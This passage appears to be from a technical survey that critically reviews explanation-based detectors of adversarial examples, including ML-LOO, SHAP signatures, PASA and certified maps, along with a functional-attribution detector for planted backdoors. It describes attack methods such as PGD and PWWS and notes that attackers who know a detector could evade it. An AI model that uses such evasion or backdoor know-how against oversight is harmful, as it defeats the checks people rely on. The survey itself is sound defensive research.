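Jha and colleagues first tested the score on unfamiliar data. On MNIST, 70% of the digits scored above 0.85, compared with only 19% of clothing images and 26% of letter images. Rejecting every image that scored 0.85 or lower would stop most of the clothing and letters, but also 30% of the ordinary digits. As the researchers rotated the digits further, up to 50 degrees, both the score and the model's accuracy fell.

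The paper also reports tests with FGSM and PGD attacks on MNIST, with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks on ImageNet, and with patch attacks on 1,000 photographs. Adversarial examples mostly got low scores. The paper presents these results as curves, without an AUC or error rates, so they are hard to compare with those of other detectors. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, separated unfamiliar images from digits slightly better than integrated gradients did, and plain gradients did worse.

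In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, reviewers asked whether the score beats ordinary confidence. A network's raw probabilities are often too high. Platt scaling corrects them by fitting a simple curve on held-out data, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. At the reviewers' request, Jha and colleagues added a comparison with calibrated confidence on rotated digits, but one reviewer still couldn't tell whether the new score was better. Its main advantage is that it needs no held-out data, but the reviewer pointed out that most developers have such data anyway.

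The same reviewer doubted the theorem meant to justify dividing attributions by feature values. With a baseline of zero, that ratio is the average gradient between the baseline and the input. Jha and colleagues drop a second-derivative term to treat it as an estimate of how sensitive the score is near the input. This estimate can be far off. In the earlier example of a score that levels off, the ratio is one half but the local gradient is zero. However, the reviewer also thought that the method didn't need the theorem, since it is plausible enough that resetting important features is a good way to look for a flip.

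However, the score covers only changes that reset features. PGD shifts every pixel slightly, and setting some pixels to black never produces such a shift. Even among the changes the score covers, random sampling can miss the one that flips the class. Another reviewer warned that an attacker who knew about the attribution map could build adversarial examples with high confidence scores. PASA, the detector described earlier, adds random noise to the input instead of resetting features.

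### Restoring what an explanation leaves out

An explanation often selects part of the input, such as the quarter of an image with the highest attributions. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a selection is enough to determine the model's prediction. They divide a photograph into 196 patches, keep the 49 with the highest attributions and set the rest to zero. Then they restore some of the hidden patches and check whether the predicted class changes. In one case, a vision transformer still classified an image correctly as a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME selected, but restoring three more patches changed its prediction to "coral reef".

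The selection is hard-stable at radius $r$ if no way of restoring up to $r$ patches changes the class. Soft stability replaces this yes-or-no test with a rate:

$$\tau_r = \Pr\bigl[\text{the class stays the same}\bigr],$$

where the probability is over a random choice among all the ways of restoring at most $r$ patches. A rate of exactly 1 is hard stability.

Estimating the rate is easy. Jin and colleagues draw $N$ random restorations and count how many keep the class. To get within ε of the true rate with probability $1-\delta$, they need

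$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

which comes to 150 samples when ε and δ are both 0.1. The number of patches doesn't appear in the formula, so the method works on any model that someone can run 150 times.

The estimate takes little computation because it ignores rare failures. With 147 hidden patches, there are 10,879 ways to restore at most two. If just one of them flips the class, the true rate is 0.9999, and 150 random draws have about a 1.4% chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling certificate for hard stability, but it doesn't show that every restoration keeps the class. If 22 random restorations all keep the class, the certificate gives 90% confidence that at most 10% of restorations change it. They acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial".

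A real all-or-nothing certificate already existed, though it applies to a modified classifier. The method, called multiplicative smoothing, averages the model's outputs over many copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability λ. Restoring one feature can then move any class probability by at most λ. The leading class loses at most $\lambda r$ and the runner-up gains at most $\lambda r$, so the class is safe as long as

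$$r < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities. With λ = 0.25, the certified radius can never exceed 2, even if the averaged classifier is completely sure. A smaller λ allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate, because it sees less of each image.

Jin and colleagues tested both approaches on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. The sampled rates remained informative at radii where the smoothing certificates no longer guaranteed anything. On images, LIME and SHAP selections had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selections. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate but slightly reduced accuracy.

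Both measures cover only the return of original content that the explanation had hidden, so they don't cover adversarial perturbations, which introduce new pixel values. They also test the prediction for the masked image. The complete photograph appears only once all 147 patches are back, and a high rate at a radius of two gives almost no information about the prediction for that photograph. Jin and colleagues don't compare the rate with the model's confidence, which might predict it reasonably well.

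### Deciding when to trust an explanation

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, measure explanation stability for tabular data such as credit and census records. They combine the feature rankings from three explanation methods, including integrated gradients. Then they make about 100 altered versions of a record and compare each version's ranking with the original's, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. The average correlation is the record's stability score.

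Vascotto and colleagues make each altered version by moving the record slightly towards a typical record from a nearby cluster, so the version should still look like real data. They discard versions whose predicted class differs from the original, and tune the size of the alterations so that at least 95% of versions remain. The score can't measure prediction stability because it leaves out the cases in which the prediction changed.

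A second step guards against a record scoring high by chance in an unreliable region. A nearest-neighbour model predicts the record's score from the scores of similar records, typically seven. The method labels the explanation "robust" if the record's own score and the predicted score both reach 0.80, "uncertain" if only its own score does, and "non robust" if its own score is below 0.80.

The method labelled 63% of 1,000 records from a census dataset as robust, 7% as uncertain and 30% as non-robust. These labels can depend heavily on how the three explanations are combined. On a small cancer dataset, 62% of records were robust with the combined rankings, but all of them were when Vascotto and colleagues averaged the attributions instead. On a mushroom dataset where the network made no mistakes, the method labelled 98.8% of explanations non-robust. Vascotto and colleagues attribute this result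 to using the same threshold for every dataset.

No one knows how stable an explanation ought to be, so one study tested its stability score indirectly. It trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset and checked whether the networks agreed more often on records with stable explanations. On home-equity loan data, the networks agreed on 82% of records with a stability score of at least 0.80 and on 56% of the others. Across the seven datasets where the networks sometimes disagreed, the score's AUC for telling agreement from disagreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.73, so on some datasets it was no better than guessing.

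The score averages a random sample of mild changes, so it can easily miss a nearby input with a very different map. Vascotto and colleagues leave detecting attacks to future work, and they don't test whether the model's confidence would predict agreement between networks just as well.

### Certified maps

Anani and colleagues do cover the worst case, for individual pixels of a map. They label the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. Then they make 100 copies of the photograph with random noise added and recompute the map for each. They certify a pixel's label if they can infer from this sample, with high confidence, that the pixel keeps the label in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise the method abstains.

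The certified label holds for every change to the photograph with an L2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share τ of the area to its left. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, $R$ is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. Sampling can't miss a worst-case change within this radius in the way it can for soft stability, because the formula already allows for the worst direction. It can only go wrong by misjudging the share of noisy copies, and Anani and colleagues set the allowed chance of that at 0.1%.

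The radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of L2 size 0.10 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shifts each pixel value by about a fifteenth of one brightness step. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007 would be about 27 times as large.

They certified maps from 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that the models had classified with high confidence. When computed at the pixel level, maps from most gradient-based methods had almost no certifiable pixels, as expected for networks whose gradients change erratically with small changes in the input. RISE and LRP did best overall. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the effects, while LRP passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules.

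However, stable maps weren't always useful. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients at a late layer of one network, they could certify most pixels, but the maps were nearly constant grids. In composites of four photographs, these maps were no better than chance at locating the photograph that contained the class in question.

The certificates apply only to the smoothed map, so a prediction could flip within the radius while every certified pixel kept its label. The same kind of noise can also certify the class directly, without an explanation. If a classifier picks one class on at least 90% of noisy copies of an input, then with σ = 0.15 the majority answer holds for every change up to an L2 size of 0.19. Anani and colleagues present this older result only as background. It gives a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's flip distance, which makes it a natural benchmark for attribution-based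 confidence, but Jha and colleagues didn't compare the two.

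## Benchmark tests of detectors on images

A detector that uses explanations has to reduce an attribution map of possibly thousands of numbers to one suspicion score. Jha and colleagues' masking test did this by blackening the pixels with the highest attributions and checking whether the class changed. Other detectors measure how widely the attributions spread, feed them to a second network trained to recognise suspicious ones, or add noise to the image and measure how much the attributions change.

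Most of these detectors date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers tested them mainly on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The networks were small by today's standards, so the AUCs don't show how well the same detectors would do on current models. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

### The spread of the attributions

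Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, noticed that the leave-one-out attributions of adversarial images vary more than those of normal images. Their simplest detector has three steps:

1. Set each input number to zero in turn and record how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls. If $x_{(i)}$ is the image with number $i$ set to zero, the attribution is $\phi_i = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{(i)})$.
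2. Compute the interquartile range of the attributions, $\mathrm{IQR} = Q(0.75) - Q(0.25)$, where $Q(q)$ is the value that a share $q$ of the attributions fall below.
3. Flag the image if the interquartile range is above a threshold.

The interquartile range ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the attributions. If seven of eight attributions are 0 and the last is 0.9, the range is 0. If the eight are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the range is 0.2. The score therefore rises when many pixels have small positive and negative attributions, and one dominant pixel has no effect on it. A small adversarial patch might escape detection for that reason, but Yang and colleagues didn't test patches. The standard deviation and one other measure of spread worked slightly less well in their tests.

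The detector's score probably depends heavily on the model's confidence. With two classes, if masking a pixel narrows the gap between the class scores by a small amount $s$, the probability $p$ of the predicted class falls by about $p(1-p)s$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 when $p$ is 0.6 but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999, so pixels with the same influence on the class scores produce a spread about 240 times as wide at the lower probability. DeepFool and the standard Carlini–Wagner attack stop just past the class boundary, where the model is unsure, so the model's probability might be enough to detect many of the same images. Yang and colleagues compare their method with three other detectors but not with that probability.

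An attacker can get round the simple version by pushing the image further into the wrong class. Yang and colleagues found that the interquartile range then stops working well, and they developed ML-LOO, the multi-layer version, in response. They reasoned that a network may still show signs of uncertainty in its middle layers even when its final answer is confident. For a hidden unit $n$ with output $f_n(x)$, the attributions are

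$$\phi_{n,i} = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)}).$$

These attributions need no extra runs of the model because the masked images already pass through the hidden layers. ML-LOO computes the interquartile range for each unit it uses and combines the ranges by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Fitting the weights requires adversarial examples, which the simple version doesn't need. Both versions run the model once for every masked number, which means 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

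For each attack, Yang and colleagues made 2,000 adversarial examples from correctly classified images. They trained the detector on half of them, together with the originals, and tested it on the other half. Besides the attacks introduced earlier, they used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's decisions, and JSMA, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST and two common designs, ResNet and DenseNet, on the CIFAR photographs. The last row of the table shows what happened when the detector had seen only Carlini–Wagner examples in training:

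| Images and network | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Boundary | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, trained on Carlini–Wagner only | 0.796 | 0.879 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.984 |

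In the transfer test, the detectors recognised three unfamiliar attacks, DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and JSMA, which tend to stop near the decision boundary as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. Yang and colleagues conclude from the test that the detectors can recognise unfamiliar attacks, but this is hard to defend for FGSM. At a false positive rate of 1%, the transferred detector caught 4% of FGSM examples and 21% of PGD examples, compared with 82% and 96% when trained on the same attack.

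Even a detector trained on the attack it was tested on could do badly at that rate. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 against the Carlini–Wagner attack but caught only 7% of the adversarial images.

The detector's performance also depends on how confident the model is in the adversarial examples used for training. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on Carlini–Wagner examples that crossed the decision boundary by a range of margins, so that the model's confidence in them resembled its confidence in normal images. On new examples from the same mixture, the AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.649 for the best rival. It was 0.988 for examples with a very large margin, but only 0.711 for examples that barely crossed the boundary. The standard attack produces examples that barely cross, and the detector had scored 0.995 against it when trained only on such examples. The near-perfect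 scores in the table may therefore largely reflect training and testing on attacks with the same narrow range of confidence.

### A classifier trained on SHAP values

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, also look inside the network, but they keep all the attributions instead of summarising their spread. Their method works as follows:

1. Build a collection of normal and adversarial images. For each adversarial one, pick an image, an attack, a distance measure, the attack's settings and a wrong class at random, and keep the result only if the model outputs that class.
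2. For every image, use a fast version of SHAP to compute how much each unit in the next-to-last layer contributes to each class. The full list of values is the image's "signature".
3. Train a small neural network to tell normal signatures from adversarial ones.
4. Compute the signature of each new image and pass it to this network.

The CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 units in that layer, so a signature has 640 values, one for each unit and class pair. When an attack made the classifier label a picture of a car as a cat, the signature mixed patterns typical of cars and cats. Fidel and colleagues projected all the signatures onto a plane, where the normal images formed ten clusters, one per class, and most of the adversarial images formed a separate cluster.

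They trained the CIFAR-10 detector on 19,463 normal and 10,134 adversarial images and tested it on another 9,339 normal and 7,995 adversarial images. Its AUC was 0.966, and a similar detector for MNIST reached 0.967. To simulate unknown attacks, they left out one combination of attack and distance measure at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The overall AUCs barely changed, at 0.965 and 0.973.

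The result looks much better than ML-LOO's transfer to FGSM, but the test was easier because ML-LOO had trained on a single attack, while this detector had trained on all the attacks but one. When PGD under one distance measure is left out, the training set can still contain PGD under another, along with the very similar BIM. The experiment shows that a detector with a broad training set can handle one more attack of a familiar type, but it is weaker evidence about a new kind of attack.

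It is also unclear what SHAP contributes. Suppose the explanation is of the class score, which in the last layer is a weighted sum of the 64 outputs $h_j$. The SHAP value of unit $j$ for class $c$ is then

$$\phi_{c,j} = w_{cj}\,(h_j - \bar h_j),$$

where $w_{cj}$ is the weight and $\bar h_j$ the unit's average output on reference images. Anyone who knows the 64 outputs can compute all 640 values. This remains true if the explanation is of the probability, because the rest of the network depends only on those outputs. The signature may put the information in a form that is easier to learn from, but it can't add any. A detector trained directly on the 64 outputs would have settled whether the explanation helps, and Fidel and colleagues don't report one.

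### Reconstructed maps and ensembles

Yang's and Fidel's groups both used the classifier's internal layers. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a detector on saliency maps of the input, using plain gradient maps of normal and adversarial images. AmI, another 2018 detector, identifies neurons tied to facial features, so it works only for face recognition.

Training on labelled maps still requires adversarial examples. Reconstruction avoids this by learning only what normal maps look like:

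1. Compute the saliency maps of many normal images.
2. Train an autoencoder on them, which is a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code.
3. Rebuild the map of each new image and measure the error.
4. Flag the image if the error is larger than for, say, 95% of normal maps.

The autoencoder should rebuild familiar kinds of map well and unfamiliar ones badly, but an adversarial image may have a map that is normal for a class other than the predicted one. In the earlier example, where a classifier mistakes a sandal for a shirt, the map might look like any other sandal's, and an autoencoder trained on all classes together would rebuild it well. The defender therefore needs a separate autoencoder for each class, so that the sandal's map goes to the one trained on shirts, which should rebuild it badly. Even then, the error is useful only if the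 normal maps within a class resemble each other, which is more likely for centred digits than for photographs of dogs in different places.

MagNet, an image detector from 2017, reconstructs the image itself. Bhusal and colleagues, who built the noise-based detector PASA, included MagNet in their 2024 benchmark. Its average AUC was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.79 on CIFAR-10 but only about 0.35 on ImageNet. They had no published MagNet design for ImageNet and reused the one for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet figure is a poor guide to the method. The benchmark doesn't include a detector that reconstructs saliency maps.

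Ensemble detectors combine several explanation methods, because a perturbation that leaves one map looking normal may disturb another. Examples are ExAD, which Vardhan and colleagues introduced in 2021, and the earlier X-Ensemble. They compute attributions for an image by several methods, pass them to networks trained on attributions of normal and adversarial images, and combine the outputs. Bhusal and colleagues object that this requires advance knowledge of the attacks and many adversarial examples for every explanation method. They compare PASA only with detectors that don't train on adversarial examples, so their results don't include ExAD.

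Combining detectors' results can also raise the number of false alarms. If five detectors each wrongly flag 2% of normal images and their errors are independent, an ensemble that flags an image whenever any of them does will wrongly flag 9.6%. Requiring detectors to agree would reduce false alarms but would miss attacks that disturb only one of the maps.

### Change under added noise

PASA compares an image with a noisy copy of itself. It works in four steps:

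1. Add random noise to the image $x$ to get $x'$. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the image's brightness range.
2. Compute the prediction sensitivity, which is the total change in the class scores $Z$: $\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x') - Z(x)\rVert_1$.
3. Compute the attribution sensitivity, which is the total change in the integrated gradients: $\delta_2 = \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert_1$.
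4. Compare both with thresholds set on normal images to give a chosen false positive rate.

The notation $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values. The paper describes the final decision in two incompatible ways. In one passage, PASA rejects an image if either statistic fails its threshold, and in another only if both do. If each threshold wrongly flags 5% of normal images and the errors are independent, the first rule flags almost 10% of normal images and the second flags 0.25%.

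Bhusal and colleagues call the detector unsupervised and "attack agnostic", since it learns its thresholds from 5,000 normal images per dataset. But they chose the noise level by trying increasing levels, resetting the thresholds each time, and keeping the level that gave the best detection on a validation set that included adversarial examples. As a fraction of each image's brightness range, the chosen level was 0.005 for MNIST, 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.35 for ImageNet. For a photograph that uses the full range, 0.35 corresponds to about 89 of the 255 steps, far more than most of the perturbations the detector was meant to find.

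Adversarial examples also showed which side of the threshold is suspicious. On MNIST, noise changed the scores and attributions of adversarial images more than those of normal images, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it changed them less. A defender with only normal images could measure how much noise usually changes their scores and attributions, but couldn't tell whether unusually large or unusually small changes were suspicious. Making these choices therefore requires some knowledge of attacks, although PASA can then fit its thresholds without adversarial examples.

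Bhusal and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the images lie. They argue that adversarial digits stay close to normal digits, and that noise moves them away. Adversarial photographs, in their account, lie far from the training data, where a bit more noise makes little difference, while normal photographs lie close to class boundaries and react strongly to noise.

Their own tests of the individual statistics don't fit this account well. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, prediction sensitivity had an AUC of 0.95 against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.77 to 0.99 against FGSM, but only 0.08 to 0.30 against PGD. An AUC of 0.08 means that the statistic separates the two groups well but in the wrong direction, and reversing it would give 0.92. So with the same network and noise, adversarial images from FGSM and PGD appear to fall on opposite sides of normal ones.

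Attribution sensitivity had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.98 against the same PGD attacks. This is some of the clearest evidence in the benchmark that attributions can provide information beyond the model's output. It also contradicts the earlier argument that attributions change in proportion to the output. If they did, attribution sensitivity would rank images in nearly the same order as the output-based statistic and would be redundant.

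The advantage didn't carry over to every network. Against PGD on ImageNet with a ResNet, attribution sensitivity alone had an AUC of 0.13 to 0.23 and prediction sensitivity alone had 0.78 to 0.83, yet the combination had 0.97 or 0.98. An AUC requires a single score for each image, and the paper doesn't give a formula for merging the two statistics into one, so it's hard to tell how adding attribution sensitivity, which did worse than chance on its own, improved the result so much.

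### PASA's results and the disagreement over ML-LOO

The benchmark compares PASA with four detectors that need no adversarial examples for training: MagNet, feature squeezing, TWS and U-LOO. Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes. TWS is a noise-based method that uses only the model's probabilities. U-LOO, Bhusal and colleagues' own variant of ML-LOO, flags an image if the interquartile range of its integrated gradients is too large.

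The attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM at four strengths each, from ε = 8/255 to 64/255, plus a self-adjusting version of PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack, both with ε = 0.15. The first five columns of figures are average AUCs over all of these. The last is PASA's average over FGSM, PGD and BIM at the smallest strength only:

| Images and network | PASA | U-LOO | MagNet | Feature squeezing | TWS | PASA at ε = 8/255 |
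|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

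PASA has the best average everywhere except on MNIST. But strong attacks raise the averages on photographs. A perturbation of 64/255 can shift every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which a person would usually notice. At 8/255, a common limit for attacks on photographs, PASA is useful on some networks and mediocre on others.

PASA's detection rate at low false positive rates also varied a lot. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, it detected 82% of Carlini–Wagner examples on the CIFAR-10 ResNet but 7% on the VGG network. Against the weakest PGD attack on the ResNet, where its AUC was 0.83, it detected 13%.

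U-LOO's averages of 0.51 and 0.61 on CIFAR-10 seem to contradict Yang and colleagues, who tried the same statistic with integrated gradients on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. They called it competitive, though weaker than leave-one-out and the detectors that use several layers. They tested it on FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA attacks and report curves without AUCs.

Differences between the attacks may explain part of the gap. The Carlini–Wagner attack in *ML-LOO* minimizes the L2 size of the change, while the one in the PASA benchmark can shift each pixel by up to 0.15. If the spread of attributions mainly reflects the model's uncertainty, it should detect the *ML-LOO* version much better. But the attacks can't explain the whole gap, since both studies used FGSM, and U-LOO's AUC against it on the ResNet was only 0.53 to 0.60. The networks also differed, and the baseline for integrated gradients may have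 differed too.

The comparison is weak evidence about ML-LOO itself. U-LOO replaces leave-one-out with integrated gradients, uses only the final output and drops the trained classifier, so it lacks most of what made ML-LOO work. Bhusal and colleagues made these changes so that every detector in the comparison would train without adversarial examples. Their result does show that a wide spread of attributions doesn't identify adversarial images under every explanation method.

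Some of the ImageNet figures look suspicious. Against the BIM and Carlini–Wagner attacks, MagNet's AUC was between 0.02 and 0.04, so it rebuilt nearly every adversarial photograph more accurately than nearly every normal one. A change of at most eight brightness steps could hardly cause that, and PGD with the same limit left MagNet's AUC at 0.51, as expected from such a small change. U-LOO's AUC also fell to between 0.11 and 0.19 on the same two attacks. The pattern could be explained by the experiment scaling or cropping the attacked images differently from the normal ones, though the paper doesn't discuss this. If so, PASA's AUC of 0.95 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the ImageNet ResNet is also unreliable.

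PASA's results also differ greatly between PGD and BIM, although the two attacks are nearly the same. On MNIST, its AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 against PGD but between 0.55 and 0.62 against BIM, and it was 0.58 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the weak results to the low resolution of the digits, which gives integrated gradients fewer pixels to work with. But PASA easily detected PGD and FGSM examples, which have the same resolution. In this benchmark, PGD started from a random point and took 40 steps, while BIM started from the original image and took 10. PASA may be detecting traces of such details more than anything adversarial images have in common.

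The reported margins of error, mostly 0.01 to 0.03, come from drawing test images ten times and understate the uncertainty. When Bhusal and colleagues retested PASA alongside its separate components, its AUC was 0.38 instead of 0.58 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, and 0.61 instead of 0.74 against the weakest PGD attack on the VGG network.

PASA did little better than chance against a version of PGD that limits the L2 size of the perturbation. With that limit (ε) set to 64/255, PASA's AUC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.59, and the other four detectors scored between 0.38 and 0.55. These perturbations were about 34 times smaller in L2 size than those of the ordinary PGD attack with the same ε. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may miss such small changes.

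Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA on non-image data, using an updated version of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of computer network traffic recorded in a controlled environment. A small neural network labelled each record as normal traffic or an intrusion. PASA's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 against five attacks, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for U-LOO. However, the attacks altered the recorded features directly, and the researchers warn that the altered values might not be possible in real traffic. The paper gives two figures for the classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test set, 99.04% and 80.18%, so it is unclear how good the classifier was.

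### Attributing a prediction to trusted images

A more recent detector, described by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attributes a prediction to other inputs instead of scoring pixels. It measures how well a set of trusted images, which the model is known to handle normally, accounts for the model's behaviour on a new image. If none of the trusted images account for it, the prediction is suspicious.

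They designed the method mainly to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training and later triggers with a particular pattern. It has four steps:

1. Collect the trusted images, 2,500 of them in the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests, and a second set of normal images to guide the next step.
2. Change the model's weights slightly and at random, many times over, while keeping them close to their trained values and the model accurate on the second set.
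3. After each change, record the error $\ell = -\log p$ for every trusted and new image, where $p$ is the probability of the class that the original model predicted. Each image ends up with a long series of errors.
4. Compute the correlation between the new image's series and each trusted image's series, and flag the new image if the average is low.

For a set $T$ of trusted images, the score is

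$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \operatorname{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_z).$$

Suppose a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A random change that damages its wing detection will raise the error on most aeroplane pictures, so their error series will be correlated. If a hidden trigger makes the model call another image an aeroplane, the same change may hardly affect that prediction, while a different change that doesn't affect predictions for normal aeroplanes may disrupt it.

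This detector needs no adversarial examples for training. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it on adversarial images with the same settings as in their backdoor experiments, which avoids the difficulty with PASA's noise level. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUC was 0.982 against PGD, 0.972 against AutoAttack, 0.880 against FGSM and 0.888 against Square, an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

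All four figures come from a variant of the method that needs the whole batch of test images at once. It correlates every image with every other, turns the correlations into distances, maps the images onto a plane so that nearby images stay together, and scores each one by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues think part of the gain in this setting comes from anomalous images that resemble each other and form clusters. A lone adversarial image among thousands of normal ones may therefore be harder to detect. The researchers report no adversarial AUCs for the version that scores each image as it arrives.

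PASA's AUCs on a similar CIFAR-10 network were 0.83 against PGD and 0.87 against FGSM at ε = 8/255. The 2026 figures are higher, especially for PGD, but PASA judges images one at a time. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also don't state how large the perturbations in their test were, and they don't run any rival detector on the same adversarial images. They describe this part of their evidence as preliminary.

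The method is also slow, because the model must process every image again after each change to the weights. With 2,000 changes it took about 0.12 seconds per image on an H100, a fast data-centre chip, so the website with a million images would need about 33 hours on one chip. Using 250 changes cuts the time to about 0.015 seconds per image, or roughly four hours for the website, and reduced accuracy only slightly in a backdoor test.

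## Benchmark tests of detectors on text, medical data and prompts

Attacks on text have to add, delete or replace whole characters or words, whereas an attack on a photograph can darken every pixel by a single brightness step. The obvious way to measure the size of a text attack is to count the replacements, which is an L0 measure. But a count isn't enough, because inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and then the prediction ought to change. A small change must therefore also keep the text's meaning and grammar. Readers can see such a change, but they have no reason to suspect it if the new sentence reads naturally.

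Health records are partly discrete too, and a clinician may notice an implausible entry at once. An attack on records also has to produce values that could really occur. PASA's good results on network traffic were in doubt because the attacks tested there may not have met this requirement.

### SHAP values of altered text

Spell-checkers can catch attacks that introduce typos, so Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, looked for a way to detect attacks that use synonyms. They used an attack called PWWS, which has three steps:

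1. Replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and record how far the classifier's output probability changes.
2. For each word, find the synonym that changes the probability most.
3. Replace words one at a time, choosing them by a combination of the two measurements, until the predicted class changes.

The first step is leave-one-out, so the attacker relies on an attribution method as well.

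Huber and colleagues adapted Fidel and colleagues' image detector to text, but computed SHAP values for the words instead of for units inside the network. The target model was a Bi-LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions. They cut every text to 100 words, so each had a signature of 100 SHAP values per class, which they gave to three kinds of classifier. Half the texts in each dataset were adversarial, and they used 80% of the data to train the detector.

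They report F1 scores. If $P$ is the precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are adversarial, and $R$ is the recall, another name for the true positive rate, then F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. The last column gives the F1 of an earlier detector that looks for the unusual word frequencies that synonym attacks tend to produce:

| Dataset | Texts | SHAP, neural network | SHAP, random forest | SHAP, support vector machine | Word frequency |
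|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four topics) | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | not reported |
| IMDb film reviews | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Yelp reviews | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | not reported |

The SHAP detector looks much better than the word-frequency detector, but Huber and colleagues copied the word-frequency figures from the paper that introduced that method. Both papers used PWWS to attack a Bi-LSTM, but they trained separate networks and may have used different texts.

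The detector often failed on a dataset it wasn't trained on. When trained on Yelp, it had an F1 of 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. When trained on IMDb, it had an F1 of 0.56 on SST-2, and when trained on SST-2, it had 0.42 on IMDb. Under the usual definition of F1, flagging every text in a balanced test would give 0.67. However, the F1 scores in the table all equal the detectors' accuracies, so they may be averages over the two classes, and random guessing would then give about 0.5. The two lowest transfer scores, 0.56 and 0.42, are poor under either definition.

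SHAP values may also give the detector the classifier's confidence, as they may have done with images. The values for a class add up to the difference between its probability for this text and its average probability, so the detector can recover the confidence by adding them. PWWS stops replacing words as soon as the predicted class changes, which should leave many adversarial texts close to the decision boundary, with low confidence.

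Two of the paper's other results fit this explanation. When Huber and colleagues projected the AG News signatures onto a plane, the normal texts formed one cluster per topic, while most of the adversarial texts formed a single cluster regardless of their original topic. Uncertain predictions would probably cluster in the same way. A linear detector also reached only 0.67 on AG News, compared with 0.91 for the random forest. No weighted sum of the four class probabilities can separate the uncertain texts from the confident ones of every topic, because the uncertain texts lie between the confident groups. The paper doesn't test a detector on the four probabilities alone, which would have shown whether the explanation is correct.

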